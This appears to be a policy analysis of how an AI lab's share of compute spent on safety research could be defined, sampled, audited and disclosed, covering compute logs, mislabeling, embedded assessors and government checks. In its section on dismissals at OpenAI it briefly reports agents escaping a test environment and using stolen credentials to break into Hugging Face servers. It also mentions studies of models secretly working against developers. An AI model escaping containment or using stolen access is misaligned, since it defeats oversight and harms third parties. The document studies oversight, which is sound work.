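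The safety share can vary widely depending on whether it is measured by compute, staff or combined spending. Epoch AI estimates, partly from press reports, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, $2.7 billion on running models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Suppose, for simplicity, that the entire $2.9 billion paid for research staff, and that safety had 6 percent of the research compute and 25 percent of the staff. Safety would then have received $246 million of compute and $725 million of staff costs, which is 14 percent of the combined $7 billion. The company could truthfully report a safety share of 6 percent by compute, 25 percent by staff or 14 percent by combined spending.

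The spending share is closer to the compute share at a company that spends more on research compute relative to staff. Epoch AI's figures for two Chinese developers, taken from their stock-market documents, are an example. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of that year. Research compute was therefore almost three-quarters of the combined amount at both, compared with 59 percent in the Anthropic example.

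Staff time is also harder to divide. If a lab has 20 safety researchers, 50 capability researchers and 30 engineers who run the computers both groups use, safety's share is 20 percent of all staff but 29 percent of researchers. People also move between projects, and few keep exact records of their hours.

AI agents make the share even harder to measure, because an agent can start experiments that use far more compute than the agent does. Suppose a lab runs ten agents, each using one unit of compute. Three study records of a model's behavior for signs of deception. The other seven work on capabilities, and each starts experiments that use another nine units. Safety would get 30 percent of the agents' time but only about 4 percent of the compute (3 of 73 units).

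A lab could also measure the share by counting tasks. To build its automation index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July records and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator judged how automated they were. Anthropic could add a safety label to each task. But a simple count would give a two-hour test the same weight as a month-long training run, and Claude would be judging its own work.

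Compute is still the best basis for a commitment, because computers can record their use automatically. Alongside safety's share of compute, the lab should publish the share of its staff who work on safety. Otherwise, it could meet the commitment by having a few people run very large experiments of no value.

### Counting publications

Outsiders who can't see a lab's records can at least count what it publishes. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's online index. The OpenAI posts went back to 2016 and the Anthropic posts to 2021, while the DeepMind index began in 2023. Finke used a Google model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve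 to each company's safety share over time.

Safety's share of publications fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke, but it may be due to missing data. A commenter pointed out that the count had left out a separate alignment site where Anthropic publishes much of its safety work. Another noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main language models, which lowers its safety share.

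The main problem is that labs choose what to publish, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. They rarely reveal research that would help a rival build a better model, but many are willing to publish safety work. Suppose a lab carries out 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and publishes 8 of each. Half of its publications are about safety, although only a tenth of its projects were.

Publications also differ greatly in the amount of work they describe, which may range from a week's work by one person to a year's work by fifty. Finke considers this the study's biggest fault and suggests weighting publications by their number of authors. That would bring the count closer to staff time but still leave out unpublished work. And 59 posts over ten years is about six a year, far too few to check a quarterly promise.

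### Recording what the chips did

To measure resources instead of output, an auditor needs a complete record of the company's computing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for one. The company would log every job that runs on its chips, with its chip-hours and chip type. For a research job, the log would also identify the owner, the code and the data. It would link the job to the agent that started it and to any further jobs that job started, so an auditor could trace experiments back to the agents behind them.

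The company would then convert the chip-hours to a common unit. This matters if safety teams tend to get older chips. With 1,000 old chips for safety and 1,000 new ones for capabilities, safety has half the chip-hours. If a new chip does four times as much work, safety has only 20 percent of the computing power.

Next, AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs, and the company would estimate how much compute sat idle. In Dean and Larsen's example of the resulting disclosure, 64 percent of all compute goes to capability research, 4 percent to other research, and 4 percent to classifiers that check for misuse, while 7 percent is idle. Most of the remainder serves customers. If all the "other research" is safety research, safety gets 4/68, or 5.9 percent, of research compute. Counting the classifiers as safety research raises this share to 8/72, or 11 percent. Leaving the classifiers out but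 adding idle compute to the research total lowers the share from 5.9 percent to 4/75, or 5.3 percent.

Where the line between safety and capabilities is unclear, Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, defend a similar rule. They think it is much better to count harmless work as capability research than to leave capability research out. They would also ignore disputes about activities that use very little compute. They want a definition that reasonable experts would apply the same way, even when they disagree about how useful the work is.

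They wrote this definition for a limit on capability research, but it would also suit a minimum share for safety, because a lab couldn't meet its promise with work that mostly made its products better. But some of the most useful safety research, like reinforcement learning from human feedback, advances both safety and capabilities. A lab that got no credit for such work might switch to research that was easier to label but less valuable. The boundary also matters when setting the share, since spillover caused nearly all the regret in Gan's test of flat shares.

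A complete log matters as much as accurate labels. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company could get around nearly any limit on AI research by doing the prohibited work on unmonitored compute. Leaving compute out of the log can also inflate the safety share. If a lab uses 20 of its 100 units of compute for safety but omits 20 units of capability research from the log, its safety share appears to be 25 percent (20 of 80) instead of 20 percent. An auditor therefore has to compare the log with all the chips the lab owns or rents. Anthropic's filing names its largest chip contracts, which would be a useful place to start.

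### How many jobs would an auditor have to check?

At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August, so no auditor could review every job. An auditor can instead sample jobs at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used. A job that used 1,000 chip-hours is 100 times as likely to be drawn as one that used 10. The fraction of sampled jobs that are safety research is an estimate of safety's share of the compute.

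The typical size of the chance error in that estimate is its standard error. For a true share p and n independently drawn jobs, it is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

With a share of 20 percent and a sample of 400 jobs, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. In 95 percent of such samples, the estimate will fall between about 16 and 24 percent. Halving the error takes four times as many jobs, so reducing it to half a point takes 6,400.

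The auditor can often get a more precise estimate by checking all the largest jobs and sampling the rest. Suppose 50 jobs use 60 percent of the compute. If the auditor checks all of them and samples 350 of the others, the standard error falls to about 0.9 points, assuming safety's share of the remaining compute is also 20 percent. Jobs from the same project tend to be alike, so a sample of 400 jobs from ten projects is much less informative than a sample of 400 jobs from 200 projects.

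Wrong labels are a more serious problem than sampling error. Suppose safety's true share of research is 20 percent, but the lab labels 5 percent of its capability work as safety. Capability work is 80 percent of the total, so this adds 4 percentage points to safety's share and the lab reports 24 percent. An auditor who samples jobs and accepts the lab's labels will also get about 24 percent. Checking 6,400 jobs instead of 400 will narrow the margin of error but won't bring the estimate closer to 20 percent.

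Honest labeling mistakes also tend to raise the reported share when safety is the smaller category. If safety is 20 percent of a lab's research, and the lab labels 5 percent of its capability research as safety and 5 percent of its safety research as capability, the first error adds 4 points and the second removes 1. The reported share is then 23 percent. With a true share of 6 percent, the same error rates would produce a reported share of 10.4 percent.

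An auditor who can recognize mislabeled work does not need a huge sample to correct the figure. In the example with a reported share of 24 percent, one-sixth of the compute labeled as safety is capability research. If the auditor draws 200 jobs from that category, again in proportion to compute, about 33 will be mislabeled. Correcting for them brings the estimate back to about 20 percent, with a standard error of 0.6 points. Recognizing those jobs is the hard part, and may require reading the code and asking the researchers how they intended to use the results.

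Dean and Larsen suggest a version the public could see. Each disclosure, perhaps every two weeks, would describe about 30 non-capability projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a sixth of the compute in that category were mislabeled, a sample of 30 would almost certainly include at least one mislabeled project. Readers would still have to spot it from the company's description. Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand a company trying hard to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with further safeguards.

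### How large a shortfall does each schedule create?

The imaginary lab's three rules differ in how far the lab falls short if it ignores an increase in its obligation. The table assumes a standard error of 2 points and an overstatement of 4 points throughout, although both would vary somewhat with the true share.

| What the lab ignores | True shortfall | Shortfall in standard errors (400 jobs) | Apparent result with 4 points of mislabeled work |
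|---|---|---|---|
| Step: the score passes 180 | 20 points | 10 | 16 points short |
| Staircase: the score passes one threshold | 5 points | 2.5 | 1 point short |
| Sliding scale: the score rises by three points | 3 points | 1.5 | 1 point above |
| Sliding scale: the score rises by one point | 1 point | 0.5 | 3 points above |

A sample of 400 jobs would easily show that a lab had ignored the step, even if the labels were wrong. It would usually show that a lab had ignored one stair if the labels were right. Detecting a one-point shortfall on the sliding scale would take about 6,400 jobs and nearly perfect labels. If Dean and Larsen's 6 percent means six percentage points of research compute, even their improved audit could miss a whole stair.

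This is an advantage of the step rule only when a lab ignores the step entirely. A lab that owes 30 percent and spends 27 is three points short under any rule, and equally hard to catch. Small missed increases on the sliding scale also add up. If the lab stays at 10 percent while its score climbs from 170 to 180, it ends up 10 points short, which a modest audit would detect.

### Companies that relabeled their costs

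A Chinese tax break shows how companies behave when a label is worth a lot of money. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu (2021) studied a program that cut the corporate tax rate from 25 to 15 percent for companies that qualified as high-tech. Among other conditions, companies had to spend a minimum share of sales on research and development. From 2008, the minimum was 6 percent for small companies, 4 percent for medium-sized ones and 3 percent for large ones.

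Many companies reported just enough research spending to qualify. Those just above the thresholds also reported unusually low other administrative costs, which suggests that they had relabeled ordinary expenses as research. Chen and co-authors estimated that relabeling accounted for 24.2 percent of reported research spending. If a lab reported a safety share of 30 percent and had relabeled the same fraction of it, its true share would be about 23 percent.

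The comparison is loose because the Chinese companies saved tax on all their profits by qualifying, while an AI developer might gain less from relabeling or face closer attention. But the boundary between safety and capability research is probably at least as vague as that between research and administration, so there is little reason to expect the problem to be smaller at an AI lab.

A sliding scale wouldn't remove this incentive. Under either design, a lab that would otherwise miss its required share for the quarter has a reason to relabel other work as safety research. A lab that must spend 21 percent on safety and has spent 19 is in much the same position as one that must spend 30 and has spent 28. The pressure to relabel is greatest just after a lab crosses the step rule's threshold.

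Chen and co-authors also simulated alternatives and found that a threshold worked better than an ordinary tax credit when relabeling was common. This somewhat supports requiring a minimum share rather than rewarding a lab for each unit of safety research it reports. It doesn't help much in choosing between the step and the sliding scale, since both require a minimum.

Auditors can also use the method. If safety's share rises by 10 points in a quarter while product testing's share falls by 8, the auditor should check whether the work changed or was only relabeled. The owner, code and data recorded in the compute log would help the auditor tell which happened.

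### Publishing the work instead of judging it

The AI Futures Project suggested in August 2026 that regulators could mostly avoid deciding what counts as safety research by requiring each developer to spend a minimum share of its compute on research that it publishes, or to donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits. A developer that used this compute for capability research would bear the full cost while its competitors shared the benefits. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and would give the developer a $30 million advantage if the result stayed secret. Publishing the result would remove most of that advantage, so the developer would do better to run the experiment on its ordinary research compute.

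The minimum would start at a low share of all compute, such as 5 percent, so that little would be lost even if the developer effectively used all of it for capabilities. Regulators would adjust the rules until the research seemed to be improving safety without advancing capabilities too much, and then raise the minimum to perhaps 25 percent. In the project's main example, 70 percent of compute serves customers and 5 percent goes to capability research, so safety's 25 percent is 83 percent of research compute, far more than the imaginary lab is ever required to devote to safety.

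By default, the developer would publish all the code and the results of every job. The regulator could give advance approval to withhold some kinds of code, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and have instructions to make sure that any progress on capabilities was published.

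Finke's count is misleading because labs choose what to publish. Under the rule, a lab would have to publish everything it did with its safety compute, so outside researchers could judge all of that work. They might recognize disguised capability research more readily than a small audit team would, but they couldn't tell how much compute a project had used. A lab could run the same test 1,000 times, publish one modest result and count all the compute as safety research. Auditors would still have to match each publication to the log and check whether the experiment needed to be so large.

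Publication could also make the research less useful. If it would leak a company's best algorithms and production code, the company may not want its safety teams to use them, and the teams might work on older or simplified systems instead. A method that detects deception in a simplified model may fail on the model the company uses. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this conflict and is unsure how much redaction to allow. More redaction makes it easier for safety teams to study the newest systems, but also easier for companies to hide capability research.

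Publication would not stop spillover either. The project assumes that the 25 percent of compute spent on safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent directly on capabilities. That would double the effect of the developer's capability budget, and rivals could also use the published part of those advances.

The project also describes an alternative that it considers competitive. The developer would keep its safety research private, while outside auditors checked that the work was safety research and estimated how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. The regulator would then adjust the minimum according to the size of this spillover, but the proposal doesn't specify in which direction. A large spillover could justify a lower minimum because the research speeds up AI, or a higher one because less of the research is purely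 about safety.

By November, the project's researchers were emphasizing this kind of checking more. Lifland proposes regular compute reports, verified by outside auditors, as the first step toward slowing AI development. A lab can also combine publication with private audits. Suppose the imaginary lab must use 30,000 units of compute for safety research. It publishes the work behind 24,000 of them, and auditors privately review the other 6,000. If a sixth of the private work is capability research that the auditors fail to recognize, the error is 1,000 units, or one percentage point of the lab's research compute. If all 30,000 units were private, the same failure rate would make the error 5,000 units, or a whole stair.

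## Who could check the accounts, and with what access?

An auditor can sample a compute log only if the developer hands it over. As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have asked an outsider to check how it divides its compute. The outsiders now working with OpenAI and Anthropic mostly study how models behave and whether safeguards work. Several kinds of checker could examine how compute is divided, each better placed for some parts of the work than for others.

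| Checker | What it could establish about a safety share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | The index score, the compute used and the purpose of each job | Works for the developer |
| Paid outside auditor | Whatever its contract covers | The developer chooses and pays it |
| Embedded assessor | Unreleased models' scores, and the purpose of jobs by talking to researchers | The developer limits its access and can redact its reports |
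| Government body | Potentially everything, if it can demand records | No agency appears to have this task |
| Whistleblower | Whether a particular team got its compute | Sees part of the company and risks dismissal |
| Cloud provider | How much compute a customer used, and perhaps for what type of work | Can't see the purpose of a job or the customer's other chips |

### What the White House Accord covers

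On September 29, 2026, six companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of AI safety promises. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company should have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that tests them again, and an independent board committee that oversees the reports from both.

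At a meeting with officials on December 3, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance.

None of this covers how a company allocates its compute. The outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. An auditor could find that they all do and still not know whether safety research got 3 percent of the company's compute or 30 percent.

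The Accord is also voluntary. It sets no penalties, names no supervising agency and has no detailed standards for what the auditors must test. The companies are still free to add requirements. If the January standards required a complete log of research compute, the new internal teams could check the log, and a later promise about the safety share could be checked against it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

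Altman promised on September 12 that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On November 16, the company announced agreements with four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, and talk to the researchers responsible. Their subjects are narrower than that list suggests:

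- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A second assessment, of the company's monitoring, still depends on agreeing its scope.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, with a longer follow-up planned for early 2027.
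- Goodfire will study models' inner workings during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms appear in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. None of the published terms mentions compute allocation.

Limits on access would also make such a check harder. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. A safety team that couldn't get enough chips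 would probably complain on Slack, and its members might not be on the approved list.

OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. These are fair points in defense of a pilot, but this one falls well short of what Altman promised.

Under its terms, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction would matter a great deal in an audit of the safety share. Suppose a researcher told Apollo that a team had relabeled product work as safety research. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo couldn't find proof elsewhere, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. Apollo would therefore need the job records as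 well as the conversation.

### Anthropic's arrangement goes further

Anthropic has begun carrying out its plan for embedded assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by October 15, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

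Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, and only METR is in the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture will test models and safeguards through its AI business, Faculty.

The METR team is probably the outside group best placed to check a safety share. Compute isn't among the three off-limits categories, and METR saw compute data during its separate review of Anthropic's pace of progress, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic also writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can verify that a developer is keeping its safety commitments. But Anthropic has made no commitment about the safety share, and neither announcement assigns anyone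 to check how it allocates compute.

Publishing the result could be harder than obtaining it. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers information about compute commercially sensitive. But METR could publish a percentage, which reveals much less than a total. For example, it could report that safety received 21 percent of research compute without revealing how many chips Anthropic has. Readers would then depend on METR's judgment of what counted as safety.

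### Who pays the assessors?

Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work directly, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.

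Accenture seems to fail the second condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025. Harsh findings about Anthropic's safety work could hurt sales that Accenture also profits from.

METR pays for its own work at Anthropic and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. But companies let it work with unreleased models and use their products without paying for all the computing, and METR has disclosed that this encourages "a cordial relationship", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some critics, among them David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, doubt that METR is independent, because it has links to people who work at Anthropic or have invested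 in it.

The developers' power to choose assessors and set their terms may matter more than the money. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release and got four. According to a standard that several evaluators follow, 20 or more are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

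Financial auditing supports his argument. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but the law requires the audit and defines much of what it covers, so a company can't respond to an awkward question by narrowing the contract. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for the regulator, and a bank can't decline to renew them. Anthropic thinks the funding should come from a common pool or from governments in the long term. That would address the payment problem, but companies might still choose their assessors.

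### Could a government demand the records?

Government bodies have tested models for years, but mostly for dangerous abilities and security flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's voluntary work with the US and UK institutes this way. That experience would help the institutes determine a lab's index score, but not how the lab used its chips.

The US government has mostly chosen voluntary measures. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that an interagency group Trump announced on October 4 will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI labs, and California sued OpenAI in November over the conduct of its agents.

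Investigations and lawsuits can reveal facts that companies would not otherwise publish. The campaign site Not For Private Gain (2026) cites evidence from the Altman trial that the safety committee of OpenAI's board twice formally requested delays to models, and at other times caused delays by asking for more data. This suggests that a board committee can be an effective internal check. But the public learned of the committee's actions through litigation, and still lacks details of when and why it acted. Court cases are far too slow for checking a quarterly promise.

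### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees supplied the best evidence so far that a safety team received less compute than its company had promised. The six people who told Kahn about OpenAI's Superalignment team spoke anonymously, and more recent events show why.

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. In early October, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

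Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and implied he had leaked its intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denies sharing any. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three fired researchers said they feared the firings had discouraged their former colleagues from speaking freely.

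OpenAI gave a different account in its statement in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had uncovered a further breach of trust that their letter didn't mention. It did not explain what that breach was. It said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and still intended to bring in outside assessors.

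Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both would discourage anyone who might report that a safety team didn't get its promised share of compute, because a company would almost certainly treat figures on its compute use as sensitive. OpenAI's account implies that employees can be fired for passing such information to outsiders without approval, and the researchers' account implies that they can be fired even for approved conversations. A developer could reduce the problem by stating in writing that employees may tell a named assessor how much compute their team requested and received. The head of a safety team who had asked for 10,000 units and got 4,000 could then report the shortfall without guessing which policy applied.

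Such reports could reveal a problem, but each would cover only one team, so an auditor with the full log would still have to calculate the share.

### How much access is enough?

The Hugging Face investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, gives an idea of what a small team can do. Goyal, Cen and Ho note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that OpenAI limited the researchers to seven questions agreed in advance, didn't let them query the main model involved, and could redact any non-public information. The researchers had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

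If the same three people spent six eight-hour days on a sample of 400 research jobs, they would have about 22 minutes per job. That may be enough to read a job's description and glance at its code, but it isn't enough to question the researchers about borderline cases. With 6,400 jobs, they would have less than a minute and a half per job.

Goyal and colleagues tested how far auditors can make up for limited access with other resources. They varied three things: how much of a model's inner workings the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how much computing capacity the auditor had. ("Compute" in this study is the auditor's own, not the developer's.) For each combination, they trained a small neural network to carry out the audit and measured how well it did. They repeated this for three tasks:

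| Task | What helped most |
|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | More queries and compute |
| Detect whether a developer swapped a model's real answer for its answer to another input | Access to the model's inner workings |
| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | Access to one internal layer, with modest help from queries and compute |

They conclude that access, data and compute can partly replace one another, so an auditor who can't get more access may be able to negotiate for more data or compute instead. How much of one makes up for a lack of another depends on the task. When the auditors looked for kinds of lies that they hadn't trained on, more compute helped, but more access did not always help.

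These experiments involved questions about models, and the first two used small artificial models, so they don't show how to audit a company's research budget. Still, the first two tasks differ in much the same way as sampling error and mislabeled work in a compute log. More data reduces sampling error, but detecting mislabeled work calls for deeper access.

### What chips and cloud records can prove

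Technical checks could reduce how much an auditor has to take on trust. The simplest is a signed job log, in which the software that assigns jobs to chips records each job with a digital signature and a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone later alters an entry, the code in the next entry no longer matches, and hiding the change means rewriting every entry after it. An auditor who saved the latest code each week would notice the rewriting. But the signatures don't prove that the entries were true when recorded or that the log covers every chip.

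Trusted hardware could help reveal jobs missing from the accounts. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are working on. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it produced the model, and inspectors would compare the fingerprints with those records. Someone would also have to track chip sales so that a developer couldn't build up a secret supply.

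Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a developer ran an unlogged job on 2 percent of its chips, a random sample of 150 would include at least one of those chips about 95 percent of the time. The developer could still hide the job by leaving those chips off the list from which inspectors drew the sample.

Cloud providers already keep some of the necessary records because they bill customers for computing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that providers could use mostly non-confidential information to establish how much compute a job used and whether it was large-scale training or inference. A large training run usually keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, while inference rises and falls with customer demand.

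A cloud provider could confirm how much compute a lab rents from it, and an auditor could check the lab's log against that figure. But the provider may have a conflict of interest. Google, for example, sells compute to Anthropic and also competes with it.

Distinguishing training from inference is of limited help in measuring the share of compute used for safety, because safety researchers do a lot of both. They train models to test whether deception emerges, and they run models thousands of times to look for it. Reinforcement learning also combines the two, because the model learns from answers it has to produce first.

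No technical check can establish whether a job was safety research, because the checker has to know what question the researchers were trying to answer. Two teams could each train a small model for 100 chip-hours, one to see whether rewards for finishing tasks teach it to lie, the other to make it better at programming. The chips, hours and network traffic could be identical, and the code might differ only in the tests and the data.

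The hardware is also not ready for the more ambitious checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify rules on AI development, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programs. It notes that some of the technology has not yet been built or stress-tested. A lab that wanted to adopt a safety share in early 2027 could use signed logs and cloud bills immediately, but would have to rely on people for the remaining checks.

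### Does either schedule need more access?

Checking what share a lab delivered requires the same access under the step rule and the sliding scale, so they differ mainly in when someone needs to see the scores of unreleased models.

Suppose an assessor visits the imaginary lab once a year. Between visits, the lab keeps giving safety work the share of compute it owed at the last visit, while its score rises by 3.5 points a quarter. Under the sliding scale, safety work loses roughly 25,000 to 37,000 units of compute by the time the lab reaches the top of the scale. Under the step rule, safety work loses nothing if the lab crosses 180 just in time for a visit, and 60,000 units if it crosses in the following quarter. The average loss is 30,000 units under both rules, so neither needs more frequent visits than the other to provide the same average protection.

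The step rule makes the date of a visit more important. A lab that knows the date could finish its new model just after the assessor leaves and gain three quarters at the lower share. An auditor who later examined the records could discover the shortfall, but the research would already be late.

Short assignments suit neither rule very well. Apollo's team will be at OpenAI for four months, and a lab gaining 14 points a year would gain less than five in that time. Under the sliding scale, such a team would see about a quarter of the climb from 170 to 190. Under the step rule, four months could cover most of the period in which the lab is close to 180, but only if the team arrived at the right time. One or two permanent embedded assessors could see each new internal model's score as soon as the lab tested it, and call in a larger team when the compute needed auditing.

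## What must each design disclose, and what would count as a breach?

An embedded assessor can look up an unreleased model's score, but everyone else has to rely on what the lab publishes. The lab would have to publish mostly the same information under both designs.

| Disclosure | Step commitment | Sliding scale |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as safety research | A list of the work that counts, and a rule for work that also advances capability | Same |
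| What the share is a share of | Research compute on every chip the lab owns or rents | Same |
| Measuring period | A quarter | Same |
| Labeling rules | Who labels each job, and who can overrule them | Same |
| Delivered share | Every quarter | Same |
| Log of revisions | Each change, with its date, reason and effect | Same |
| The rule | The threshold (180) and the two shares (10 and 30 percent) | The formula, with its floor and ceiling |
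| The signal | The test protocol, and the date a model first reached 180 | The test protocol, and a score with its error every quarter |
| The share owed | 30 percent, once the time allowed to comply has run out | A new figure every quarter |

The date a lab crosses the threshold is useful only if the lab also confirms every quarter that it hasn't crossed. Otherwise the public can't tell a lab at 170 from one at 185 that has crossed without saying so. So both designs require regular testing, but under the step rule the lab publishes only a yes or a no.

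The log of revisions matters because labs can change their promises without anyone else's agreement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) lists unilateral revision among the weaknesses of voluntary AI commitments, and adds that when one lab weakens its standards, the market pushes others to follow. A useful log entry would show how a revision changes safety's share at the lab's current score. If a lab at 182 moved its threshold from 180 to 185, the entry would show the share falling from 30 percent to 10 percent, which would make it hard for the lab to call the change a clarification. Any revision that lowers the share should take effect only after a delay, perhaps two quarters, because otherwise a lab that was about to miss its share could rewrite the rule first.

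No US law seems to require these disclosures. The Institute for Progress notes that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act requires disclosures specific to automated AI research. It wants companies to voluntarily publish much more, including how they divide their compute. Its suggested breakdown covers several kinds of training, other research and customer use, but has no separate line for safety, so a lab could publish all of it without revealing what share of its compute goes to safety.

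### What rivals could infer from the share

Under the sliding scale, anyone can use the formula to calculate a lab's index from the percentage it publishes. If the imaginary lab publishes that it owes 18 percent, its index is 178. If its best public model scores 174, rivals then know that it has an unreleased model four points better, which is between three and four months of progress at the recent pace. A few quarters of such figures would also show how fast the lab is improving.

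Under the step rule, the same lab would publish that it owes 10 percent, so rivals would learn only that its score is below 180. On the day one of its models reached 180, the lab would have to announce it, so rivals would also learn the date. Under the sliding scale, rivals would learn a lab's score every quarter while it was between 170 and 190. Outside that range they would learn little, because every lab below 170 owes 10 percent and every lab above 190 owes 30 percent.

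How much this matters is disputed. Anthropic has argued that details of its speed-up would help rivals, but a single score contains no methods. The Institute for Progress recommends publishing the gap between a company's public and internal models, and thinks the public interest in such company-level figures outweighs their commercial sensitivity. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a lack of shared measurements could intensify competition between developers. The warning is about AI that speeds up its own development, but it also applies to these scores. A lab that knows its rival is at 178 may worry less than one that suspects 190, though it could also speed up if it had assumed 170. A lab that wants to keep its score private still has an understandable reason to prefer the step rule.

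A lab could limit what it reveals under the sliding scale in several ways. The table uses the example of a lab that scores 178, is required to deliver 18 percent, and does so.

| What the public sees | What rivals learn | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|
| "18 percent", at once | The index is 178 | Nothing |
| "18 percent", two quarters late | The index was 178 six months ago | Six months' warning of any shortfall |
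| "Between 15 and 20 percent" | The index is between 175 and 180 | Sight of shortfalls within the band |
| An auditor's statement that the lab met its share | Nothing about the index | The size of the share, and any way to check the auditor |

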